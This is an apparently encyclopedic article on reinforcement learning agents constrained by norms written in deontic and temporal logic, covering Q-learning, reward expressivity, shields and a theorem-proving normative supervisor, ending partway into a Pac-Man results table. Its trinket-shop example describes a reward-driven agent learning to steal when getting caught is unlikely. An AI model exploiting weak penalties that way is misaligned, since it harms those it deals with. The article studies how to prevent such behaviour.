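# Reinforcement learning constrained by norms stated in logic

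## Reinforcement learning, norms and the proposal to combine them

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a designer assigns to events, such as one point for each empty can that a cleaning robot picks up. A norm is a statement about how an agent ought to behave, such as a traffic rule or a ban on serving alcohol to minors. Since the mid-2010s, some researchers have tried to combine the two by writing norms as logical formulas that the agent must respect while it pursues its reward.

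Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, proposed that the agent should maximise its reward over "only those state-action pairs that maximally satisfy the norms". At least three kinds of system fit this description, and they behave differently once a norm becomes hard to keep.

### How the agent learns

The usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state, picks one of the actions available there, receives a reward and moves to a new state. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), and transition probabilities Pr(s, a, s′), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, the chapter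 *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on how the state is described, since the description has to include everything about the past that matters for the future. This requirement is awkward to meet when norms refer to the past.

As an example, an agent moves on a three-by-three grid. Each cell is a state, and the actions are up, down, left and right; a move off the edge leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts in the lower-left corner. Entering the upper-left corner gives a reward of 10, entering the upper-right corner gives a reward of 6, and either one ends the episode (a single run). All other moves give no reward.

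A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. "Go up twice" is one policy for this grid, and "go right twice, then up twice" is another. To compare them one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the standard choice is the discounted return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first move, R₂ is the reward after the second, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, going up twice earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, while the longer walk to the other corner earns 0.9³ × 6 ≈ 4.37. An agent guided only by reward should therefore go to the upper-left corner.

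At the outset, though, the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards. Q-learning, a method that dates from 1989, lets it find a good policy anyway. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. The entry is its current estimate of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each move it corrects the entry it has just used:

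Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate is the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best action in s′. The step size α sets how much of this difference each update removes.

Suppose α = 0.5 and every entry starts at zero. The first time the agent steps up from the middle-left cell into the upper-left corner, the entry for that move rises from 0 to 5. The next time it steps up from the start, it reaches a cell whose best entry is 5, so the entry for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. With repetition, the effect of the reward spreads backwards from the goal to the start, and the two entries approach their true values of 10 and 9.

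Q-learning provably converges to the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The drawback of this condition is that an agent that learns only from reward has to make bad moves to find out that they are bad.

### How to state a norm

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning but not for taking pieces, or it may learn to take pieces and still lose. Many norms, however, concern how a goal is achieved. Traffic rules, for example, limit the ways a driver may reach a destination.

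Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. O p means "it is obligatory that p", F p means "it is forbidden that p" and P p means "it is permitted that p". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), one of these is enough to define the others: p is forbidden when not-p is obligatory, and permitted when not-p is not obligatory. For example, F(speeding) means O(not speeding), and P(parking) means there is no obligation not to park.

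Two properties of obligation matter for a learning machine. The first is that an agent can violate an obligation. In the logic of necessity, "necessarily p" implies p, but "obligatorily p" does not imply p, since people fail to do what they ought. The second, which is more disputed, is that obligations can conflict. The best-known system, standard deontic logic, rules this out with the axiom that if p is obligatory, then not-p is not obligatory. Yet a robot with a long list of rules from several sources can easily have obligations that conflict.

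Most norms are conditional. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, write O(α|β) for "α is obligatory when β", as in O(stop | red light). (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent has several reward functions.) A permission usually works as an exception to an obligation. For example, P(not stop | red light and emergency) exempts an ambulance on call from stopping at the red light.

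These formulas refer to things like red lights and emergencies, while an MDP contains only states and actions. The labelling function connects them by listing the propositions that are true for each state and action. In the grid, for example, it labels the upper-left cell upperLeft and the middle cell centre. Whether the agent keeps a norm depends on these labels, so it can break even a correctly written norm if a camera mistakes a red light for a green one.

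Many norms also involve time, and the researchers express these in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about sequences of states. They mainly use three of its operators.

| Operator | Meaning | Example in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| always, □φ | φ is true at every step | □¬upperLeft: the agent never stands in the upper-left corner |
| eventually, ◇φ | φ is true at some step | ◇upperRight: the agent reaches the upper-right corner sooner or later |
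| until, φ U ψ | φ stays true up to the step at which ψ becomes true, and ψ does become true | ¬upperRight U centre: the agent keeps out of the upper-right corner until it has visited the centre |

The "until" example breaks the Markov condition. An agent just below the upper-right corner cannot tell from its cell alone whether it may enter the corner, because the cell does not record whether the agent has been to the centre. The usual solution is to run an automaton alongside the MDP. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels in sequence and tracks the formula's status. Here it needs three states, "waiting", "satisfied" and "broken". The agent then treats the pair of cell and automaton state as its state, and Q-learning works as before on a larger table, with up to 27 states instead of nine.

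Temporal logic has no operator for "ought". *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines a norm as a formula of a deontic logic. Neufeld and colleagues point out that no LTL formula faithfully expresses an obligation, and instead use temporal logic to describe the event of breaking one. For the obligation to stop at a red light, O(stop | red light), the violation specification is ◇(red light ∧ ¬stop), which becomes true when the agent fails to stop at a red light. A program can detect and count these violations without representing obligation itself.

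### The proposal of 2017

Arnold and colleagues presented their paper at a workshop on AI, ethics and society. Most of it criticises the plan of teaching machines ethics purely from observed behaviour, and the constructive part takes up about a page. Their basic norm has the form

C → (¬){O, P, F}{α, φ}

which reads: when condition C holds, an obligation, permission or prohibition (or the negation of one) applies to an action α or to a state of affairs φ. For norms with a temporal side they put "always" in front and allow any temporal formula as the duty.

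Their example is the three-by-three grid with two goals. For some moral reason the agent must not go to the upper-left corner, so the designer adds the norm

true → ¬atLocation(agent, upperLeft)

The condition "true" means the norm always applies. The formula lacks the F that the general form requires, but the intention is clear. The upper-left goal is easier to reach and may also have the higher reward, and an ordinary agent learns to go there. The agent with the norm learns that going to the upper-right corner is best.

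The start cell, rewards and discount used above are illustrative. The norm removes two moves, "up" from the middle-left cell and "left" from the top-middle cell. Using ordinary Q-learning over the remaining moves, the agent finds the best return still available from the start, 4.37, which is about 4.63 lower than it would be without the norm. Arnold and colleagues use the grid to illustrate the principle and give no learning curves or counts of violations, so the example explains the proposal but doesn't show how well it works in a harder environment.

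The proposal restricts state-action pairs, so a norm can apply to what the agent does in a place as well as to the place itself. Neufeld and colleagues use a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. One of their norms, F(extract | at tree), forbids cutting wood at a tree, but the merchant may still walk past the tree or stand next to it. Declaring the tree cells off limits would be a stricter rule.

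The word "maximally" also matters. An agent required to satisfy every norm has no permitted action when every available action breaks one. Arnold and colleagues expect such cases. During a drought, for example, emergency limits on water use may conflict with putting out a fire or cooling off the neighbourhood's children in a heat wave. An agent required to satisfy the norms maximally can still act, by choosing the action that comes closest to satisfying them all.

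How close the agent comes to obeying the norms can be measured in several ways. The agent could break as few norms as possible, break the least important one, or break any of them as seldom as possible, and these measures can favour different actions. Arnold and colleagues do not choose between them for the basic norms. For temporal norms, they choose to maximise the probability of satisfying a temporal formula, using existing planning algorithms. If several policies tie for the highest probability, the agent can then learn which of them brings the most reward. For temporal norms, the restriction must apply to whole policies instead of single state-action pairs, because no single move breaks a norm such as "eventually reach the upper-right corner".

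### Three readings of the proposal

Let violᵢ(s, a) be 1 if taking action a in state s breaks norm i, and 0 otherwise. Let Perm(s) be the set of actions that the norms permit in state s, π a policy, and E the expected value. The sums involving γᵗ run over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …. There are three natural ways to formalise the proposal.

| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximise reward over permitted actions only | max over π of E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], with every aₜ in Perm(sₜ) |
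| Maximise reward minus weighted violations | max over π of E[Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ) − Σᵢ wᵢ violᵢ(sₜ, aₜ))] |
| First minimise violations, then maximise reward | let Π₀ be the policies with the smallest E[Σ γᵗ Σᵢ violᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)]; then max over π in Π₀ of E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] |

In the small grid, all three methods can send the agent to the upper-right corner, but the penalty has to be large enough. With a penalty of w for entering the upper-left corner, going there earns 0.9 × (10 − w), which is less than the 4.37 earned by going to the upper-right corner only when w exceeds 5.14. At w = 3, the agent still goes to the forbidden corner, with a return of 6.3. Blocking the forbidden moves, or ranking violations ahead of reward, gives the right result whatever the size of the reward.

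The three agents differ further when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that any walk to the upper-right corner carries a one-in-a-thousand risk that a gust of wind blows the agent into the forbidden corner, and that staying at the start carries none. An agent with a penalty of 6 sets out, since so small a risk barely lowers its expected return. An agent that first minimises violations never leaves the start, because staying there guarantees zero violations and no amount of reward can outweigh even a tiny expected number of them. An agent limited to permitted actions sets out only if Perm(s) includes actions that carry a small risk of violation. If the norms leave Perm(s) empty, the formula for permitted actions has no solution, whereas the other two still yield a policy.

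*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) restricts the agent to permitted actions, both during and after learning, with a shield that blocks or replaces unsafe ones. The normative supervisor in Neufeld's dissertation, which uses a theorem prover for a deontic logic, can serve a similar purpose. The weighted sum goes back to the "restraining bolt" in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019), which adds rewards for satisfying temporal formulas to the agent's own reward. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan later replaced these rewards with punishments for violations.

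Arnold and colleagues describe minimising violations first for temporal norms, if violations are measured by the probability of satisfying the formula. Neufeld and colleagues pursue the same aim in their 2025 paper, and also rank the norms in a strict lexicographic order. They use the weighted sum and compute weights high enough to enforce the ranking. In the deterministic grid, any weight above 5.14 would be enough.

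A fourth camp proposes that machines learn their norms from people. Arnold and colleagues argued against one version of this view, the suggestion by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark that a system could infer human preferences by observing what people do, known as inverse reinforcement learning. Training language models on human feedback is a related technique. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) places hard-coded rules at one end of a continuum and this kind of learning at the other, and argues for methods that mix the two. Arnold and colleagues also call their own proposal a hybrid, in which the norms are explicit but the agent may learn them from instruction in ordinary language or by inferring an automaton from examples of good and bad behaviour.

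## The case for stating norms explicitly

Arnold and colleagues argue that a machine that learns only from rewards, or only from watching people, lacks something that written norms provide. They support this with two small examples: a shop where stealing is advantageous, and an environment where the right action depends on the past. They also argue at greater length about what a machine must be able to explain to the people around it.

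### A shop in which theft pays

An agent is in a shop with 50 dollars. It can pick up a trinket that costs 30 dollars, put it down, buy it, or leave the shop. If it leaves with the trinket, it receives a reward of 60, minus the price if it paid. If it did not pay, it is caught with probability p and receives a penalty of 100. Each step in the shop also carries a penalty of 0.1, which hardly matters here.

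| What the agent does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Leaves with nothing | 0 |
| Buys the trinket | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Steals the trinket | 60 − 100p |

Stealing has a higher expected reward than buying when p, the probability of being caught, is below 0.3, because 60 − 100p is then greater than 30. If the shop catches one thief in ten, stealing earns 50 on average and buying earns 30. If the trinket costs more than the agent has, the only honest option is to leave with nothing, and stealing has the higher expected reward for any p below 0.6.

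The agent steals when the expected fine, 100p, is less than the price of 30, so the penalty works as a second price for the trinket. Raising the penalty helps, but a shop that catches one thief in a hundred would need a penalty above 3,000. The norm F(leave | holding ∧ ¬bought), which forbids leaving with unpaid goods, doesn't depend on p. An agent limited to permitted actions buys the trinket even when p is 0.1 and buying costs 20 more than the expected fine.

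Part of the trouble is that the designer penalizes getting caught, while the norm is about stealing. Anyone who can write the norm already has the labels "holding" and "bought", and could use them to subtract an extra amount w from the agent's reward for every theft, detected or not. The expected reward for theft is then 60 − 100p − w, which is below 30 for every p once w exceeds 30. The example is therefore a good argument for penalizing the act itself, but a weak one against penalties in general.

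Arnold and colleagues also use the shop example to argue against learning by imitation. If shoppers steal because p is low, an agent that watches them and applies inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) will infer a reward that favours stealing. They acknowledge that any method that learns morality by observation has this problem, including their own suggestion of inferring norms from examples. In *AI Ethics*, a blog post about the same work, Kasenberg (2017) doubts that even IRL enthusiasts would want a robot to learn morality from observation alone.

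### A norm that depends on the past

The other example has three states and two norms, which Arnold and colleagues write with bare letters. It is easier to follow as a story about a delivery robot that moves between a depot, a junction and a customer. From the depot or the customer, the only move is to the junction. From the junction the robot can go to either place. With ○ for "at the next step", the norms are:

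□(depot → ○(junction ∧ ○customer))

□(customer → ○(junction ∧ ○¬customer))

After the depot, the robot must pass through the junction to the customer. After the customer, it must pass through the junction to the depot, the only option left because it must not return to the customer. The right action at the junction therefore alternates.

A policy that looks only at the current state can't alternate, because the junction looks the same each time. Suppose the robot turns towards the customer with probability x at every visit. Its previous turn determines where it has just come from, so in the long run it arrives from the customer with probability x and from the depot with probability 1 − x. It breaks a norm when it goes back to the place it came from, which happens at a rate of

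x² + (1 − x)²

This is smallest at x = ½, where it equals ½, so 50 percent is the lowest failure rate such a policy can have. Arnold and colleagues give it as the rate for every such policy. A robot that always turns towards the depot breaks a norm at every visit to the junction, and one that always turns towards the customer breaks one at every visit except the first.

By a standard theorem, if the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step, then at least one optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. So whatever rewards the designer assigns to the robot's moves, either "always to the customer" or "always to the depot" will earn at least as much as alternating. The designer can make all three equally good, for example by setting every reward to zero, but then the robot has no reason to prefer alternating. Standard IRL searches only among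 Markov reward functions, so it can't recover the norms.

### Adding one bit of memory

The obvious solution is to run an automaton alongside the environment, as in the "until" example on the grid, so that the robot can keep track of where it came from. This is called the product construction.

The automaton here needs two states, "customer next" and "depot next". It reads the label of each place the robot enters. On reading "depot" it moves to "customer next", on reading "customer" it moves to "depot next", and on reading "junction" it stays as it is. (An automaton for the two norms in any environment would also have to check that the junction comes immediately afterwards, but here it always does.)

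The new states are pairs (s, m) of a place s and an automaton state m. If δ is the automaton's transition rule and L the labelling function, the transition probabilities are

Pr((s, m), a, (s′, m′)) = Pr(s, a, s′) if m′ = δ(m, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The robot moves as before, and the automaton tracks its moves. Of the six possible pairs, only four can occur if the robot starts at the depot with "customer next". The designer can now give a reward of −1 for each wrong turn and 0 for everything else.

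| Current pair | Robot moves to | Next pair | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot, customer next | junction | junction, customer next | 0 |
| junction, customer next | customer | customer, depot next | 0 |
| junction, customer next | depot | depot, customer next | −1 |
| customer, depot next | junction | junction, depot next | 0 |
| junction, depot next | depot | depot, customer next | 0 |
| junction, depot next | customer | customer, depot next | −1 |

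The junction now appears as two different states, so a policy that depends only on the current pair can alternate. Ordinary Q-learning finds that policy. The values of the two correct turns converge to 0. Those of the two wrong turns converge to −1, because the robot can behave correctly after a mistake.

History-dependent rewards are now routinely handled with a reward machine, a finite automaton that outputs rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to make such a reward Markov again, and *DeepDFA* (2026) likewise restores the Markov property by tracking the machine's state. A finite automaton can't count without bound, so it can't capture a rule to return as many tools as one has borrowed, however many that is. LTL can't express that rule either. The rule needs a richer machine, such as the one that *Expressive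 Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) proposes.

The example proves that no Markov reward over the three original states captures the two norms. A reward over the four pairs does capture them, so the example doesn't rule out reward functions altogether.

Arnold and colleagues anticipated this reply. They call the extra memory "moral splitting" and object that something other than IRL would have to supply it. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) develops the objection by arguing that a learner that hasn't yet learned the norm can't determine which facts about the past to record. In an example from Kasenberg's blog post, whether a tenant must pay rent today depends on whether they have already paid this month, but a robot watching tenants can't determine beforehand that it should record this fact. If it records everything,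 it never enters the same state twice and can't learn from repetition. Kasenberg and colleagues concede that a system could learn the memory and the reward together, perhaps with a recurrent neural network, though people would then find it hard to interpret what it had learned.

One advantage of stating a norm as a temporal formula is that a program can translate the formula into an automaton, which supplies the memory the norm requires. The designer can use the automaton equally well to compute a reward or to block actions. This is therefore a reason to state norms rather than leave a learner with a fixed description of the state to discover them, but it doesn't settle how to enforce them.

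Kasenberg and colleagues also tried to demonstrate the problem in a simulation of a care robot. At each step a patient may give consent to care or withdraw it, each with probability 0.1, and the robot should provide care exactly when the last signal was consent. There are six states, which record the current signal (consent, withdrawal or none) and whether the robot provided care at the previous step. In each of 500 trials, an IRL algorithm learned from 30 correct runs of 30 steps each. The resulting agent chose the wrong action on 30 to 70 percent of steps in every trial.

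The simulation doesn't support the conclusion, however, because the robot's last action already supplies the missing memory. Using only the current state, a robot can obey any new signal and otherwise repeat its last action, and it will never make a mistake. A Markov reward of 0 for following that rule and −1 for departing from it makes the rule optimal. The failure more likely occurred because the algorithm used the six states as its only features and so searched for a reward that depends on the state alone. The robot's action affects only what the next state records about care, so under such a reward the best policy is either always to provide care or never to provide it. Both policies are wrong about half the time.

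### What a Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked more generally which tasks a Markov reward function can express. They defined a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each definition, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express. Their policies depend only on the current state, so the delivery robot's alternation is not one of their cases. Their simplest example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward function makes these four better than all the others.

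*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a condition that explains why. A set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if each state s can be assigned a non-empty set o(s) of right actions such that the policies are exactly those that always choose from o(s). If "always up" and "always left" are both optimal, then up and left are both right actions in every cell, so a policy that mixes them is also optimal. When the condition holds, one suitable reward gives 0 for actions in o(s) and −1 for all others.

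This result is more encouraging for norms than it looks. A norm such as the ban on cutting wood at a tree divides each state's actions into permitted and forbidden ones. As long as every state has a permitted action, the permitted actions can serve as o(s), and a Markov reward singles out the compliant policies. A Markov reward can also express the grid task if the state records the direction of the first move, because the right action in every later state is then to repeat that move.

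Tasks that no reward function can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists.

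Memory does not remove every limit. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in degenerate cases, no single Markov reward reproduces a lexicographic ranking of all policies, such as one that puts the norms ahead of the task reward. A single reward can still make the top-ranked policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because training in complex environments usually stops short of the optimum, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives lexicographic objectives from axioms about preferences. In its example, the agent has to keep the probability of staying safe separate from the expected reward.

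The most general result is in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022). As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) summarises it, a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if those preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about how preferences behave over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these axioms rule out incomparable values. Anyone who thinks two duties have no common measure will therefore object to any reward function that trades one against the other.

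Logic also has limits. LTL can't express a sensible robot instruction like "always be able to return to the start", because an LTL formula describes what happens, not what could happen. Skalse and Abate show that no single Markov reward captures such an instruction in every environment either. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and finds that LTL and reward machines can each express tasks that the other can't.

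### Reasons, counterfactuals and correction

The argument from accountability doesn't depend on what a reward can express. Arnold and colleagues hold that even if an agent behaves perfectly, people will want to know what it intends, why it acts as it does, which norm it is following and what it would have done otherwise. Behaviour alone doesn't answer these questions, since one person may respond to someone in pain by calling a nurse and another by holding the patient's hand, with both following the same norm. A robot that has learned to stand in line by watching people may do it correctly without representing what the line is for, and when it makes a mistake, nobody can identify the rule that needs changing.

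Members of the same group built a system that gives such reasons. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, sent a simulated robot to a shop for a pair of glasses and a watch, with enough money for only one of them. It has two rules, which apply to every object o:

□¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

◇(leave ∧ holding(o))

The first norm forbids leaving with unpaid goods and has strict priority over the second, which tells the robot to leave with as many goods as possible. The robot counts the objects for which each norm fails and chooses the plan with the least serious violations, so it buys the glasses and leaves the watch.

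When a user asks why something happened, the program first checks that it did happen. It then searches for an alternative course of action in which it would not have happened. If there is none, the robot answers that the alternative was impossible. Otherwise the program compares the violations in the actual course with those in the alternative. For example, when asked why it didn't leave with everything, the robot replies that it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. If the user asks further, the robot describes the alternative (pick up both, pay for the watch, walk out) and names the theft of the glasses as the violation.

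Kasenberg and colleagues showed 89 people recruited online transcripts with three versions of the robot's answers. One version gave full explanations in ordinary English. Another gave the same content but left the rules close to their logical form, as in "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". The third gave only vague explanations, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules. Participants rated the full version highest for intelligibility and for giving them a sense of how the robot makes decisions. They also trusted it more than the version with near-literal formulas. They trusted it more than the vague version too, but that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

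The near-literal formulas did not score significantly better than the vague statements on any of the three measures. Writing a norm in logic lets a program read it, but these participants benefited only from a good English translation. The study is also narrower than the argument it supports. Participants rated their own understanding but were not tested on whether they could predict what the robot would do next. All three versions described the same norm-following robot, so the study did not compare it with one that had learned a reward function.

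An agent with a reward function could answer some of the same questions. In the trinket shop, it could report that theft would have earned 60 − 100p and buying earned 30. To work out this counterfactual, it needs a model of the environment, which Kasenberg and colleagues assume their robot has and a plain Q-learning agent lacks. A norm lets the robot give a different kind of reason. People can accept or dispute the answer "That would have been stealing", whereas a comparison of expected rewards shows them only that theft would have earned less on this occasion. The robot can cite the rule against theft and its priority, but it cannot explain why theft is wrong.

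Correction by instruction has been demonstrated but not tested in a user study. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) extended the shopping robot so that a user can add a norm by saying "you must not leave the store" and remove it by saying "you may leave the store". The user can also ask the robot what it would have done if a norm had not applied. Without the rule to leave with as much as possible, the robot says, it would simply have walked out of the shop. If the user likes the result, they can say "make it so" to make the change real.

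This is a much more direct way to correct a machine than retraining it on new examples, but the prototype is limited. A new norm automatically takes priority over the old ones, and a user who wants to remove a norm has to state it exactly. Nothing stops a malicious user from deleting the rule against theft. The language component handles only norms with a single "always" or "eventually", so a user couldn't teach the robot the delivery norms or the rule about consent to care.

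Arnold and colleagues also claim that written norms carry over to situations the agent has never met. A norm's condition can be true in many states, so the agent doesn't need an example from each. For instance, a robot can learn that stabbing is wrong without stabbing anyone. Neither of the dialogue papers tests this claim. Abel and colleagues offer some indirect support by proving that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. However, a penalty on leaving with unpaid goods carries over to a new shop as easily as a ban does, because both use the labels "holding" and "bought". Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz concede that their method assumes a set of morally relevant propositions, and that a real robot would have to work out from its sensors which of them are true.

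## Blocking forbidden actions

An agent that can't leave the trinket shop with unpaid goods never steals, even at the start of training, whereas one that is only penalized has to steal a few times to learn that theft lowers its reward.

Deciding what to block is the hard part, because an action that breaks no norm itself can still lead to a state where the agent can't avoid breaking one. Catching such actions requires some knowledge of what may happen next, and blocking systems differ mainly in how much of that knowledge they use.

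### Shields

Alshiekh and colleagues explain shielding with a hot-water tank. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve and learns by trial and error to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. As temporal formulas, the requirements are:

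□(0 < level < 100)

□((open ∧ ○closed) → (○○closed ∧ ○○○closed))

□((closed ∧ ○open) → (○○open ∧ ○○○open))

This kind of shield enforces safety formulas. Every violation of a safety formula, such as an overflow, happens at a definite moment, and nothing that follows can undo it. The shield can't enforce a norm with "eventually", because an agent that hasn't complied yet can still do so later.

A standard algorithm turns the formulas into an automaton that reads the water level and valve setting every second and enters an error state as soon as the sequence of readings breaks a formula. The designer then supplies a second automaton, a rough model of the tank. In this model, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 when it is closed. The model only has to allow for everything the real tank can do. It contains no probabilities and nothing about energy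 use, which the agent has to learn.

Together the two automata form a game with 602 states. Each second the controller sets the valve, and the level then changes in any way the model allows. The controller wins if the game never reaches the error state. To find the states from which it can always win, the algorithm starts with all the others and deletes the losing ones round by round:

W₀ = all states except the error state

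Wₙ₊₁ = the states in Wₙ with at least one action that leads to Wₙ whatever the environment does

When a round deletes nothing, the set W that remains is the winning region. The shield allows exactly the actions that are certain to keep the game inside it:

allowed(g) = {a : a leads from g into W whatever the environment does}

For the tank, the resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres and closing it when the level is below 4 litres, although neither threshold appears in the requirements. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to the 100-litre limit. Similarly, three seconds without inflow can lower the level by 3 litres.

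Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way blocks as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation that no later choice is sure to prevent. The proof that the shield enforces the norms also depends on the model being correct.

The shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the learner a list of allowed actions, and Q-learning takes its maximum over that list. If it acts after, it replaces the chosen action when that action is unsafe. The designer then has to decide whether the learner receives a penalty for the rejected action or the reward that the substitute earned. Under either rule, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

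In tests on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game *Seaquest* and the tank, the shielded agents followed their specifications, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Most shielded agents also learned faster, presumably because they wasted less time on disasters. In one grid world, the shielded agent and an unshielded agent without a large penalty for unsafe moves both reached the best score, but an unshielded agent with the large penalty never did.

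An action mask is simpler than a shield because it filters the list of actions without first solving a game. In pure-past masking, the designer attaches to each action a temporal formula about what has already happened. On the three-by-three grid, for example, the move into the upper-right corner could require that the agent has visited the centre. A program can use an automaton to evaluate the formula at every step without forecasting. Because the mask doesn't look ahead, it prevents later problems only if the designer accounted for them when writing the formula.

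A bare refusal can also leave an agent stuck, especially one that has to build its actions from many parts. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks language-model agents' calls to outside tools, such as one to exchange a customer's purchase, against a policy written in the proof language Lean. When it denies a call, it can return the rules that failed and a plain-language hint, such as asking the customer to confirm the exchange. The model then has to correct the call. *LEANGUARD* can also search a finite set of edits for a corrected call, which it returns only with a machine-checked proof that the policy allows it.

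### The normative supervisor

A shield enforces a temporal formula, but temporal formulas are poorly suited to norms with exceptions and to duties that arise from a violation. In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a different filter, the normative supervisor, which runs a theorem prover for deontic logic in every state the agent enters. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022) describes it more fully. Because the supervisor evaluates the norms at run time, users can change them while the agent is running.

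The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic. "Defeasible" means that a conclusion can be withdrawn when more information comes in. The logic has three kinds of rules.

| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (→) | Its conclusion always follows | A sparrow is a bird |
| Defeasible (⇒) | Its conclusion follows unless another rule prevents it | At a red light, it is obligatory not to turn right |
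| Defeater (⇝) | It prevents a conclusion but proves nothing itself | At a red light with a clear road, turning right may be allowed |

To prove an obligation, the prover needs a rule whose conditions hold, and every rule for the opposite conclusion must either fail to apply or lose to a stronger rule. The designer states which rules are stronger. At a red light with traffic coming, the prover concludes that the car must not turn right. If the road is clear, the defeater blocks this conclusion, so the turn is permitted but not compulsory.

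The logic also handles "counts as" norms, which connect abstract terms to concrete events. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, gives the example of a ban on violating patient privacy. Opening a certain file breaks this ban only if, under another norm, opening it counts as violating privacy.

In each state, the supervisor translates the labels into facts and the norms into rules. It adds rules that allow only one action at a time, so that if one action is obligatory, the others are forbidden. The prover, SPINdle, derives everything that follows from these facts and rules. The supervisor removes each action the prover has shown to be forbidden, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. If no actions remain, a "lesser evil" procedure returns the actions that conflict with the fewest rules.

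This procedure has a flaw, which Neufeld later corrected. Suppose bandits attack the travelling merchant and he has a duty to negotiate, which he can fulfil by either unloading his goods or singing. The original supervisor can rule out fighting only if it derives a duty to perform some particular action. If it derives both a duty to unload and a duty to sing, each duty forbids the other action. In the corrected version, an action is a violation if the prover can derive an obligation but can't derive that the action fulfils it. This rules out fighting but allows both unloading and singing.

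### Vegan and vegetarian Pac-Man

Most tests of the supervisor use the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man eats pellets in a maze while a blue ghost and an orange ghost try to catch him. After he eats a large pellet, the ghosts are scared for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The norms forbid some of these scoring moves. A "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat any ghost, and a "vegetarian" one may eat only the orange ghost.

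Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, rebuilt the supervisor in answer set programming (ASP), in which a solver searches for sets of conclusions that fit all the rules of a program. They wrote each obligation as a weak constraint, which a solution may break for a penalty. Penalties are ranked by level, and the solver minimises those at the highest level first. They trained the agent on 250 games and tested it on 1,000. The row without a supervisor comes from Neufeld (2022), *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, where the agent trained on 300 games in the same kind of maze.

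| Agent | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 90.8% | 1,546 | 0.823 | 0.846 |
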